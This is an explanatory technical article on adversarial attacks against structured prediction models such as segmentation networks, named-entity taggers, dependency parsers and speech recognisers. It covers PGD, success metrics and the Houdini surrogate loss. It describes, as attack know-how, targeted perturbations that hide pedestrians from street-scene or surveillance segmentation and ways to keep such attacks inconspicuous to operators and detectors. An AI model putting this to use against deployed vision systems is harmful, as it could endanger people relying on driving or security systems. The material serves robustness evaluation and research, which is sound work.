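# Adversarial attacks on structured prediction models

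## What structured prediction models are and how they are attacked

Structured prediction is machine learning for outputs made up of many linked decisions. While an image classifier gives one label to a whole photograph, a structured prediction model labels every pixel in it, tags every word of a sentence, or turns a recording into a transcript. The right value for one part of the output usually depends on the values of its neighbours. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, name two properties that distinguish structured prediction from simple classification: the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the size of the output, and some mistakes are more serious than others.

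An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the input that corrupts either the whole output or a part the attacker has chosen. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

### Three kinds of output

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. The result is called a segmentation map. Much of the research uses Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) scaled these images down to 1024 by 512 pixels, so each map holds 524,288 labels.

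A tagger produces one tag per word. In named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* distinguishes persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. Under the common scheme, a B- tag marks the first word of a name, an I- tag marks each further word, and O marks every word outside a name. Four types with two tags each, plus O, make nine tags. "Mark Watney visited Mars" is tagged B-PER, I-PER, O, B-LOC.

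A dependency parser links the words of a sentence into a tree. *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, 2026) defines the tree by two rules. Every word has exactly one head (the word it depends on), except for a single root, which has none, and no chain of dependencies may lead back to its starting word. In "The dog barked", "barked" is the root and the head of "dog", and "dog" is the head of "The".

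### Scores and decoders

Write x for the input, y for a candidate output and yᵢ for the i-th part of y. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, describe a structured model as a score function g(x, y), which rates how well y fits x, together with a decoder, which returns the candidate with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax over y of g(x, y)

The difficulty is the number of candidate outputs. A 20-word sentence with nine possible tags per word has 9²⁰ taggings, about 12 quintillion. A 1024 by 512 pixel image with 19 classes has 19 to the power of 524,288 possible segmentation maps, a number with roughly 670,000 digits. For trees, *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* uses Cayley's formula, which gives nⁿ⁻² unrooted trees over n words. Any of the n words can be the root, so a 20-word sentence has 20¹⁹ possible dependency trees, about 5 × 10²⁴.

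A decoder cannot try every possible output one at a time, so the model has to build its score from small pieces. The choice of pieces determines how the parts of the output influence one another.

The simplest choice scores each part separately. A typical segmentation network computes a score f(k, i) for every class k at every pixel i, and g is the sum of the scores of the chosen classes. The decoder can therefore find the best map by comparing about ten million numbers and picking the highest-scoring class at each pixel independently. However, the network computes all the scores from shared internal features, so a change to one region of the image can alter labels in another.

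Other models score parts jointly. The standard example is the conditional random field (CRF), a model layer that scores neighbouring labels together. In the tagger that Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, built, a neural network supplies a score P(i, yᵢ) for each tag at each word, and a learned table supplies a score A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) for each pair of adjacent tags:

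g(x, y) = Σ P(i, yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁)

The table lets the model rule out impossible sequences, such as an I-PER tag straight after B-LOC. Decoding stays cheap because the table covers only adjacent pairs. The decoder moves along the sentence and keeps, for each tag, only the best sequence that ends in it. For 20 words and nine tags this takes about 1,500 comparisons. (The method is a form of dynamic programming.)

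A small example shows what the coupling means for an attacker. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, point out that "New York" is a location while "New York Times" is an organisation. Suppose that a tagger has only these two tags, with the following made-up scores:

| Tag | New | York | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Organisation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

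A tagger that decides word by word outputs location, location, organisation, which is wrong. A CRF that adds 1 point when neighbours share a tag and deducts 1 when they differ correctly outputs "organisation" three times, which scores 7 against 6 for the best alternatives. If an attacker lowers the organisation score of "Times" from 2 to 0.5, the word-by-word output stays the same, since 0.5 is still higher than the location score of 0. The CRF's output, however, changes to "location" for all three words, which now scores 6 against 5.5. Coupling can also prevent an attack from changing the output. If the attacker instead lowers the location score of "York" from 2 to 1, the word-by-word tagger changes its answer for "York" and the CRF keeps its correct one.

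Many dependency parsers fall between the two designs. The parser in *Concurrent Parsing of Constituency and Dependency* (2019) learns to predict a head for each word separately and searches for the best complete tree only at test time. The search is necessary because separate choices can break the rules of a tree. For example, two words may each pick the other as head. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) treats the search as the problem of finding the highest-weight spanning tree in a graph, which can be solved in time proportional to n². In its experiments, when the decoder of a leading parser left out the rule that a sentence has one root, 1.8% of the parser's trees over 63 treebanks were malformed, as were 24% of those for Kurmanji, which had only 20 training sentences. Because such details of the decoder can change the output, tests that attack a parser should run it with the decoder its users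 will run.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is the change δ that an attacker adds to the input x. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) limits its size. For images, the limit usually applies to each colour value separately, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no value may change by more than ε. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same budget is 8/255.

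An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can an image. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a workaround in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*. The attacker shifts the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, and then substitutes the real word closest to each shifted vector. They also note that a new word can change the correct parse of the sentence, so the attacker no longer knows which output would be wrong. This problem is rare in attacks on images.

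Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, define a white-box attacker as one with complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and cannot do this. The goal of an untargeted attack is any wrong output, while the goal of a targeted attack is a specific one, such as a street scene without pedestrians.

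### The gradient sign attack and PGD

White-box attackers treat the attack as an optimisation problem: find the δ within the budget that makes some loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, where y is the correct output. The loss has to be differentiable, which the measures that people use to judge structured outputs generally are not. Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss in their place. For segmentation the obvious surrogate is the training loss, the average cross-entropy over the N pixels,

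L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class at pixel i. For a CRF the counterpart is −log p(y | x), the negative log-probability of the entire correct sequence.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Close to x, the loss changes by approximately the gradient multiplied by δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, the loss increases most when every entry moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which is the step the formula computes.

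The approximation gets worse further from x, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. If the pixel value is again 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, four upward steps bring it to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, so the projection moves it back to 128. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired output and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that output.

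The number of steps varies widely between studies. Fischer and colleagues calculated it from the budget, which gives about 12 steps at ε = 10. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran each of their segmentation attacks for 300 steps. A model that withstands 12 steps may well fail under 300, so a robustness figure means little without the step count.

### How to score the damage

The task metric is the measure people use to judge the output. Pixel accuracy, the simplest metric for segmentation, is the share of pixels with the correct label. For example, suppose 90 pixels of a 100-pixel image show road and 10 show a pedestrian. If the model labels 8 pixels as pedestrian and gets 6 of those right, it has mislabeled 2 road pixels and 4 pedestrian pixels, so its pixel accuracy is 94%.

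The intersection over union (IoU) of a class is the number of its correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of pixels that carry the class in the prediction, the ground truth or both. The pedestrian's IoU is 6 / (8 + 10 − 6) = 0.50, and the road's is 88 / (92 + 90 − 88) = 0.94. The mean over classes, mIoU, is 0.72.

If an attack makes the model label every pixel as road, pixel accuracy drops only from 94% to 90%, but the pedestrian IoU drops to zero and mIoU drops to 0.45. Pixel accuracy weights each class by its area, and the classes that matter most for safety in a street scene are often small.

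Speech recognition uses the word error rate, which is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct transcript into the model's, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "please open the front door" and the model writes "please open a front door now", one substitution and one insertion over five words give a word error rate of 40%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

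Parsing has a similar per-word measure, the unlabelled attachment score, which is the share of words with the correct head. Like pixel accuracy, it gives partial credit and can miss serious faults. In *Please Mind the Root*, enforcing the single-root rule repaired every tree that had broken it but changed the attachment score by less than 0.01% in relative terms.

### One perturbation, many decisions

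The main difference between attacking an image classifier and attacking a segmentation model is the number of predictions the perturbation must change. An attacker fools a classifier by making one wrong class score higher than the correct one. To ruin a segmentation map of 1024 by 512 pixels, the attacker needs a single perturbation that does this for most of the 524,288 pixels.

A change to that perturbation can raise the loss at one pixel and lower it at another. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the pixels' gradients, and a sign step can move each input value only up or down. If a brighter value would help to mislabel a car pixel but make the kerb pixel beside it easier to recognise, the step follows the stronger gradient and makes the other pixel harder to mislabel. Matyasko and colleagues observe that PGD on the plain average often needs hundreds of iterations on segmentation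 models, and that stopping an evaluation early can make a model look more robust than it is.

Structured models become easier to attack than classifiers if a single wrong label makes the whole output count as wrong, because the attacker can target the most vulnerable of half a million pixels. This standard is nearly worthless as a test, however, since segmentation models mislabel some pixels even on clean images. Whether structured models are harder or easier to attack than classifiers therefore depends on how much of the output the attacker has to change.

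### Origins

Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated adversarial perturbations on image classifiers in a 2014 paper, and attacks on structured outputs followed in 2017. In March of that year, Fischer and colleagues hid more than 85% of person pixels from a street-scene network with a perturbation size ε of about 10, while over 97% of the background kept its labels. Xie and colleagues attacked both object detectors and segmentation networks with a method they called Dense Adversary Generation. In July, Cisse and colleagues used their Houdini loss in place of the task metric to attack a deep speech recogniser and a deep model for human pose, which locates the joints of a body in an image. They described these as the first successful attacks on such models. Attacks on structured prediction are still studied less than attacks on classifiers. Han and colleagues noted in 2020 that most attacks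 on language models addressed classification, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes segmentation as comparatively neglected.

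## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, call success "more ambiguous" in segmentation than in classification. An attack on an image classifier either changes the label or fails, whereas a segmentation map under attack can be 5% wrong, 60% wrong, or wrong only where a pedestrian stands. A tester has to decide which of these counts as a model failure before choosing the loss, because the loss has to push the model towards that failure.

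Most published attacks have one of the four goals below. In the formulas, ŷ(x + δ) is the model's output for the perturbed input, ŷᵢ is the i-th part of that output, N is the number of parts, and # means "the number of".

### Lowering the task metric

minimise M(ŷ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here M is the task metric, such as pixel accuracy or mIoU. The result is the model's score after the attack, with no set threshold for success. This goal suits a tester who wants to know how bad the output can get, regardless of which mistakes the model makes.

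The tester still has to name the metric, because the stronger attack by one metric can be the weaker by another. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked a model they had trained to resist attacks, using photographs from Pascal VOC and a budget of 8/255. An attack aimed at pixel accuracy left the model with 74.0% accuracy and 40.6% mIoU. A variant that gave more weight to pixels of rare classes left accuracy higher, at 77.4%, but mIoU lower, at 38.4%.

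Researchers disagree about which metric to use. Rony and colleagues count wrong pixels rather than use mIoU, because mIoU is biased towards small regions. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, worry instead that pixel accuracy, and mIoU pooled over a whole test set, can hide the loss of small objects. A count of wrong pixels better shows whether an attack has solved its optimisation problem, but a measure that gives small regions extra weight is more useful for a driving system.

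### Making a stated share of the parts wrong

#{i : ŷᵢ(x + δ) ≠ yᵢ} / N ≥ τ

Rony and colleagues call the left-hand side the attack pixel success rate and set the threshold τ at 99%. They leave out pixels that have no label in the dataset, such as object boundaries in Pascal VOC. With the threshold, the attack on each image either succeeds or fails, so a tester can report the share of images on which it succeeded.

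They concede that any threshold is arbitrary and that a lower one could also produce a poor map. A high threshold makes a successful attack more impressive, but it also makes the model look more robust than it is when the attack falls short. A model that keeps only 2% of its pixels correct counts as having withstood an attack with a 99% threshold, although nobody could use its output. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) runs attacks with a 99% target but records the share of wrong pixels that each one reached, so a reader can look up the result for any lower threshold. A perturbation that misses the chosen threshold counts as infinitely large.

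### Producing one chosen output

ŷᵢ(x + δ) = tᵢ for at least a share τ of the parts

The attacker picks a complete target output t. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar et al., 2017) gives the example of a fixed surveillance camera in a jewellery shop. The attacker uses the map the network predicted at a quiet moment as the target for every later frame, so that burglars never appear in the output.

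Targeted attacks are sometimes easier than untargeted ones. Rony and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation their attack needed against DeepLabV3+, a common segmentation network. On Cityscapes, the median was 0.24/255 for making 99% of pixels wrong in any way and 1.15/255 for producing a typical street layout. On Pascal VOC, the targeted attack needed the smaller perturbation, with a median of 0.25/255 for labelling everything as background and 0.32/255 for any wrong labels. Background is the most common class in Pascal VOC, so much of the target map was correct to begin with.

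Targeted attacks also need their own measure of success. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) scored all their attacks by the share of wrong pixels. Attacks that targeted the map of another Cityscapes image scored only around 50%. Maag et al. suggest that the two maps overlapped, since most street scenes have road and buildings in similar places. If so, even an attack that reproduced the target map exactly would leave many pixels correct, and the share of pixels that match the target would be a fairer measure.

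### Changing one object and keeping the rest

ŷᵢ(x + δ) = tᵢ for i in R, and ŷᵢ(x + δ) = ŷᵢ(x) for i outside R

R is the region that the attacker wants to change. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies backdoors planted during training, sorts these changes into four kinds that apply equally well to input perturbations. The attacker can turn an object into another object (a pedestrian into a vehicle), an object into background (a vehicle into road), background into an object (empty road into a car), or background into other background (pavement into road).

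Fischer and colleagues removed people from a network's predicted labels for Cityscapes scenes. They ran the network on the clean image and gave every pixel labelled as a person the label of the nearest pixel of another class. All other pixels kept their predicted labels. They used the resulting map as the target of an iterated sign attack.

They built the target from the network's own prediction to measure changes relative to it. The network's intersection over union was only 55.5%, so with a target built from the correct labels, the attack would also have had to fix the network's ordinary mistakes.

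Fischer and colleagues then reported two rates:

hidden = #{i in R : ŷᵢ(x + δ) ≠ person} / #R

kept = #{i outside R : ŷᵢ(x + δ) = ŷᵢ(x)} / (N − #R)

Neither rate means much alone, because an attack that turns the whole image into road hides every pedestrian, and an attack that does nothing keeps all of the background. The figures given earlier for this attack, over 85% and over 97%, are these two rates. When the researchers confined the noise to the person pixels, it still hid most of those pixels, although it needed a larger budget.

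Interpreting these figures requires knowing how large each region is. Suppose that people cover 1% of a map of 524,288 pixels. Hiding 85% of the pixels showing people changes about 4,500 labels, while mislabeling 3% of the background changes about 15,600, more than three times as many. Whether anyone would notice the background errors depends on whether they lie along the edges of objects or form a patch in the middle of the road.

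An attacker can trade one rate against the other. With ℓᵢ for the loss at pixel i relative to the target, Metzen and colleagues minimise

(1/N) · ( ω Σ ℓᵢ over R + (1 − ω) Σ ℓᵢ outside R )

At ω = 1 the attack only removes people, and at ω = 0 it only protects the background. At ω = 0.5 every pixel has equal weight, so a large background can outweigh a small pedestrian. This loss was also used to find universal perturbations, each of which hides pedestrians in many images.

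### Wrecked outputs and plausible ones

Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if a person monitoring the system would not find it suspicious, at least at a glance. The input must look almost unchanged, and the output must look roughly as expected for the scene. Untargeted attacks usually fail the second condition. In one example from Rony and colleagues, the network relabelled a photograph as a jumble of television, person and chair, which an operator or a simple filter could reject. A targeted attack that removes only the pedestrians from the output for a street scene is harder to notice, because streets without pedestrians are common.

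In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) tested three ways to keep the output plausible. In the vanishing attack, each pixel labelled as a person or rider takes the network's second most likely label. Assigning the neighbours' labels by clustering was too slow. The embedding attack adds a false person, using a mask from another source. The displacement attack removes people from one place and adds false ones elsewhere.

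A second network was trained to produce a perturbation for each image, with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the share of targeted pixels whose labels changed as planned, followed by the share of other pixels that kept their labels.

| Dataset | Vanishing | Embedding | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
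| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Adding a person was easier than erasing one on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because adding a label doesn't require matching the context, while blending one in does. The rates also depend on the attacker's resources. The attacking network behind the table was 4% of the size of its target, and one about twice the target's size raised the vanishing rate above 96% on every dataset.

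The term "stealthy" overstates some of these results. The vanishing attack on Cityscapes left the predicted labels of a quarter of the targeted pixels unchanged and altered those of about one in twelve of the other pixels, and neither rate measures whether a person would notice the attack.

A plausible output can also fool a person but be detected by a program. Maag and colleagues trained detectors on the network's uncertainty at each pixel. Against attacks that deleted a class from DeepLabV3+ outputs, the detectors scored between 80 and 100, where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The detectors did poorly against a strong untargeted attack that made the network confidently predict a few classes over large areas. A tester who claims an attack is stealthy should therefore specify whether the observer is a person or a detector.

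### Maximum damage or smallest perturbation

Once the tester has defined damage, there are two ways to search for it. A maximum-damage attack, such as PGD, fixes the budget:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A minimum-perturbation attack fixes the damage D and looks for the smallest change that reaches it:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to D(ŷ(x + δ), y) ≥ τ

The two forms can rank models differently. Suppose that the best possible attacks on two models make the following shares of pixels wrong (the numbers are invented):

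| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90% | 85% |
| 4/255 | 96% | 99% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 100% |

At a fixed budget of 2/255, model B is more robust. But if an attack succeeds only when the model gets 99% of pixels wrong, model A is more robust, because the attacker needs a budget of 8/255 against A and only 4/255 against B.

Attacks that maximize damage within a fixed budget suit tests where the budget is already agreed, such as comparisons with published results. They also suit adversarial training, which needs a quick attack because it repeats the attack throughout training. Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation suit testers who have no good reason to pick one budget. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) uses such attacks on image classifiers to report robustness as a function of the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites earlier work by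 Carlini and colleagues on the danger of relying on a single budget, where a failed attack can be mistaken for evidence that the model is robust.

Searching for the smallest perturbation is harder because the attack must both find a wrong output and shrink the change that causes it, as *AttackBench* (2024) explains for classifiers. In segmentation, each pixel adds a condition, and a full-size Cityscapes image has more than two million pixels.

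Failed searches can also distort the average. Rony and colleagues recorded each failure as a perturbation of 255/255, the largest possible. One attack in their comparison had a median size of 1.97/255 on Cityscapes but an average of 96.57/255, because it failed on about 35% of the images. The median and the failure rate describe this attack better than the average does.

Testers can convert a maximum-damage attack into a smallest-perturbation attack, or the reverse. Rony and colleagues ran PGD at a series of budgets and used a binary search to find the smallest that worked. Halmosi and colleagues scaled oversized perturbations down to fit the budget, although the scaled perturbations may no longer do the intended damage. An attack designed for a goal is not always the strongest one for it. Croce and colleagues adapted their maximum-damage attacks to find the smallest perturbation, and on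 robust models these attacks did much better than the method Rony and colleagues had designed for that goal.

### One wrong tag in a hundred words

The same choice arises with text. Suppose a tagger labels a 100-word text perfectly until an attacker makes it get one tag wrong. Tag accuracy drops to 99%, but exact match, which requires every tag to be right, drops to zero. If the attacker repeats this on 50 such texts, the attack's success rate is 1% counted by tag and 100% counted by text.

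The better measure of success depends on how the model is used. If software removes names from medical records, one missed name can expose a patient, so the tester should count the texts that contain any error. One wrong tag does little harm to an index of names in news articles, so counting the wrong tags is more informative there.

Exact match also needs a baseline measured on unattacked text. If a tagger mislabels 1% of words and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-word texts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) even without an attack.

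Han and colleagues scored their attacks both ways, on a dependency parser and on a tagger that marks each word as a noun, verb and so on:

| Model | Wrong words, before → after | Sentences with an error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 4.6% → 24.1% | 40.7% → 89.0% |
| Tagger | 3.2% → 14.5% | 45.7% → 89.0% |

By sentence, the two attacks look equally strong. By word, the attack on the parser did far more damage. Without the baseline, a reader might credit the attacker with all 89% of the faulty sentences, although over 40% had errors before the attack. (The correct answers here are those on which two other models agreed, because an edit can change the true parse or tags.)

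### What to settle before the first run

The tester must also decide which parts of the output to score. Halmosi and colleagues tested a segmentation network trained entirely on attacked Pascal VOC images. Under attack, its pixel accuracy was 39.3% with background pixels included and 8.2% without them. Croce and colleagues include the background, arguing that a real attacker would target those pixels too.

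A test of whether an attacker can hide pedestrians might fix the following points in advance. The thresholds are examples, not standards.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Region to change | Every pixel that the network labels as a person on the clean image |
| Replacement | The label of the nearest pixel of another class |
| Success on one image | At least 90% of person pixels hidden and 98% of other pixels kept |
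| Pixels that count | All pixels with a label in the dataset, including background |
| Form of the attack | Maximum damage at 8/255, repeated at 2/255 and 4/255 |
| Failed attacks | Counted as failures and kept in the total |
| Baseline | The network's pixel accuracy and IoU for persons on the same clean images |

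## Attacking the task metric when it has no gradient

PGD can't directly attack mIoU, the share of correctly located joints or the word error rate, because it follows a gradient and the gradient of these metrics is zero at almost every input. The attacker has to optimise a surrogate loss instead, and the choice of surrogate can greatly change the result.

### Why the metrics are flat

The decoder is the main reason the task metric has no useful gradient. McAllester, Hazan and Keshet, in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, point out that a model's output jumps from one discrete value to another as its weights change smoothly. The same happens when an attacker changes the input. Suppose a pixel has a score of 2.0 for road and 1.4 for pedestrian. Raising the pedestrian score to 1.9 changes neither the label nor the IoU. At 2.1 the label flips and the IoU jumps. The gradient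 is zero on both sides of the jump, so the attacker cannot tell from it that 1.9 was close to flipping the label.

Pose estimation adds a threshold on top of the decoder. A pose network produces a heatmap for each joint, and the decoder takes the highest point as the joint's position. The usual metric, PCKh, is the share of the N joints that land close enough to their correct positions:

PCKh = #{i : ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖ < αh} / N

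Here h is the size of the person's head and α is usually 0.5. If the head measures 40 pixels, a predicted elbow that is 5 or 19 pixels off counts as correct, and one that is 21 pixels off counts as wrong. The word error rate is also flat because it counts whole words. If a model's confidence in "door" drops from 99% to 51%, the transcript stays the same.

### Why the training loss can mislead

Unlike the task metric, the training loss has a gradient. Segmentation networks train on cross-entropy at each pixel, and many pose networks train on the squared error between heatmaps. Many speech recognisers train on the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which adds up the probability of the correct transcript over all the ways of aligning its characters with the recording, then takes the negative log of the total.

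However, a higher training loss does not always mean a worse output. Take a pixel with two possible classes. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.6 to 0.4, the label flips and the cross-entropy rises by 0.41. If the attack instead lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 at a pixel that is already wrong, the cross-entropy rises by 2.30 and the label does not change. An attack on the total can therefore spend its budget where the metric has nothing left to lose. (Some segmentation attacks reweight the pixels to prevent this.)

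Keshet (2014), in *Optimizing the Measure of Performance*, calls a surrogate consistent with the task loss ℓ, an error measure such as 1 − mIoU, if the weights that minimise the surrogate with unlimited training data also achieve the lowest possible expected task loss. Osokin and colleagues measure this connection with a calibration function H(r), the smallest amount by which the expected surrogate can exceed its minimum when the expected task loss exceeds its own minimum by at least r. If H(r) is zero for some positive r, a model can minimise the surrogate and still have an expected task loss r above the minimum. Even a consistent surrogate can be impractical, because H(r) may be so small that training would have to minimise the surrogate to exponentially fine accuracy.

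Cisse and colleagues note that nobody has proved consistency for losses such as CTC. They add that an attacker who raises a consistent surrogate loss can expect to raise the task loss too. Consistency supports this argument less than it seems to, because it concerns the minimum of an average loss over many inputs, which training reaches by changing the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss on one input.

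For an attacker, it matters more whether the surrogate lies above or below the task loss. If a surrogate never exceeds the task loss, raising it to 0.4 guarantees a task loss of at least 0.4. A surrogate that never falls below the task loss gives no such guarantee, because it can rise while the output stays correct.

### Losses designed for structured outputs

The made-up "New York Times" tagger shows how the main alternatives behave. It correctly tags all three words as organisation, which scores 7, while tagging all three as location scores 6. The task loss ℓ is the number of wrong tags, so it is 0 for the first tagging and 3 for the second.

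The structured hinge loss compares the correct output with the most threatening wrong one:

hinge(x, y) = max over y′ of [ g(x, y′) + ℓ(y′, y) ] − g(x, y)

Finding this maximum is called loss-augmented inference. The decoder searches for an output that both scores highly and is badly wrong. When ℓ counts wrong tags, we can do this by adding one point to the score of every wrong tag and decoding as usual. The all-location tagging's score then rises from 6 to 9 and becomes the highest, so the hinge loss is 9 − 7 = 2.

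Keshet shows that the hinge loss is an upper bound on the task loss. The model's output ŷ has the highest score, so g(x, ŷ) − g(x, y) cannot be negative. Adding this difference to ℓ(ŷ, y) therefore cannot make it smaller, and the sum is one of the candidates in the hinge loss's maximum. In the example, an attacker could raise the hinge loss from 2 to 2.9 without changing any tag, by bringing the all-location score within 0.1 of the correct one. But the hinge loss still has a gradient when the prediction is correct, as it is at the start of most attacks.

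Loss-augmented inference gets much harder when the task loss does not split into separate parts. Under mIoU, how much one wrong pixel adds to the loss depends on how many other pixels of its class are wrong, so the decoder cannot add a fixed penalty to each label. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) discusses the same difficulty for average precision, a measure of ranking quality. Fast algorithms existed for linear models, but they carried over to neural networks in only one of the two versions of direct loss minimization.

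The CRF log loss avoids this search by leaving out the task loss:

−log p(y | x) = log Σ exp g(x, y′) − g(x, y)

The sum runs over all outputs y′. In the example, the correct tagging has probability 0.49, so the loss is 0.70. A tagging with one mistake contributes as much to this loss as one with three mistakes if their scores are equal.

Direct loss minimisation follows the task loss itself. McAllester and colleagues observed that different inputs make their jumps at different weights, so the average loss over many inputs can change smoothly even though each single loss does not. They proved, for models whose scores are linear in the weights w, that

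∇E[ℓ] = limit as λ → 0 of (1/λ) · E[ ∇g(x, y_λ) − ∇g(x, ŷ) ]

where the gradients are with respect to w and y_λ is the output that maximises g(x, y′) + λℓ(y′, y). The proof needs the average over continuous inputs, and an attacker who works on one input has no such average. In the example, λ = 0.1 raises the all-location score only to 6.3. Both decoders then return the correct tagging and the difference between them is zero. The attacker gets a direction only once λ exceeds 1/3.

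The ramp loss uses the same two decodings but fixes λ at 1. It takes the maximum from the hinge loss and subtracts the score of the model's own output instead of the score of the correct output. The probit loss smooths the task loss differently, by adding random noise to the model's weights and averaging that loss over the noisy models. A small change to the input then changes the share of noisy models that make a mistake.

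| Loss | Work for one gradient | Needs a task loss that splits into parts | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hinge | One loss-augmented decoding | Yes | No |
| CRF log loss | A sum over all outputs | No, it ignores the task loss | No |
| Direct loss minimisation | Two decodings, one of them loss-augmented | Yes | Follows the task loss itself |
| Ramp | Two decodings, one of them loss-augmented | Yes | Yes |
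| Probit | Hundreds to thousands of decodings | No | Yes |

The loss needs to be splittable for speed, because there is no efficient general method for loss-augmented search otherwise. For a chain of tags, dynamic programming also computes the sum in the CRF log loss efficiently.

### Deriving Houdini

Cisse and colleagues designed Houdini to work with any task loss, like the probit loss, but with a single decoding per step. They apply the noise to one comparison between two scores, not to all the weights. If γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, then

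H(x, y) = P[ γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

The first factor reflects how confidently the model prefers its own output to the correct one. The formula can be written as H = Φ(−Δ) · ℓ(ŷ, y), where Δ is the score difference g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a score difference of −1 and a task loss of 0.5, the probability Φ(−Δ) is 0.84 and Houdini is 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42.

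A probability cannot exceed 1, so Houdini cannot exceed the task loss. It also cannot fall below half the task loss, because ŷ has the highest score, which makes Δ at most zero and the probability at least one half. As the wrong output's score rises further above the correct output's, the probability approaches 1 and Houdini approaches the task loss.

The tagger illustrates both bounds. After the attacker lowers the organisation score of "Times" to 0.5, the model outputs three location tags, which score 6, while the correct tagging scores 5.5. The task loss is 3. Houdini is Φ(0.5) × 3 = 2.07, which is below the task loss, and the hinge loss is 3 + 6 − 5.5 = 3.5, which is above it.

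To get the gradient, the attacker treats ℓ(ŷ, y) as a constant, which it is between jumps, and differentiates the probability. The derivative of Φ(−Δ) with respect to Δ is −(1/√2π) · exp(−Δ²/2). By the chain rule,

∇ₓH = (1/√2π) · exp(−Δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · [ ∇ₓ g(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓ g(x, y) ]

Ordinary backpropagation computes the two gradients in the brackets. A step along ∇ₓH raises the score of the wrong output and lowers the score of the correct one. For Δ = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, the number in front of the brackets is 0.12.

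That number is positive whenever the task loss is, so a sign step or a normalised step discards it. The size of the task loss therefore doesn't affect the step's direction when the attack is on one input and scores the output as a whole. The metric can still influence the attack through the choice of ŷ. The metric also matters if the attacker sums Houdini losses over several inputs or several parts of an output, since those with larger losses then get more weight.

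The exponential can stall the attack. Cisse and colleagues expect the two scores to be close in a trained network, which keeps the exponential near 1, but scores added up over half a million pixels can be far apart. At a difference of 15, the exponential is about 10⁻⁴⁹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero even though the brackets still contain a usable direction. An attacker who takes sign steps can avoid this by leaving out the exponential.

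### Starting from a correct prediction

If the model's output is correct, ŷ equals y and the task loss is zero. Houdini and its gradient are then also zero, so an untargeted attack could not start from a correct prediction. Cisse and colleagues solve this by using a different output as ŷ, for example the one with the second-highest score.

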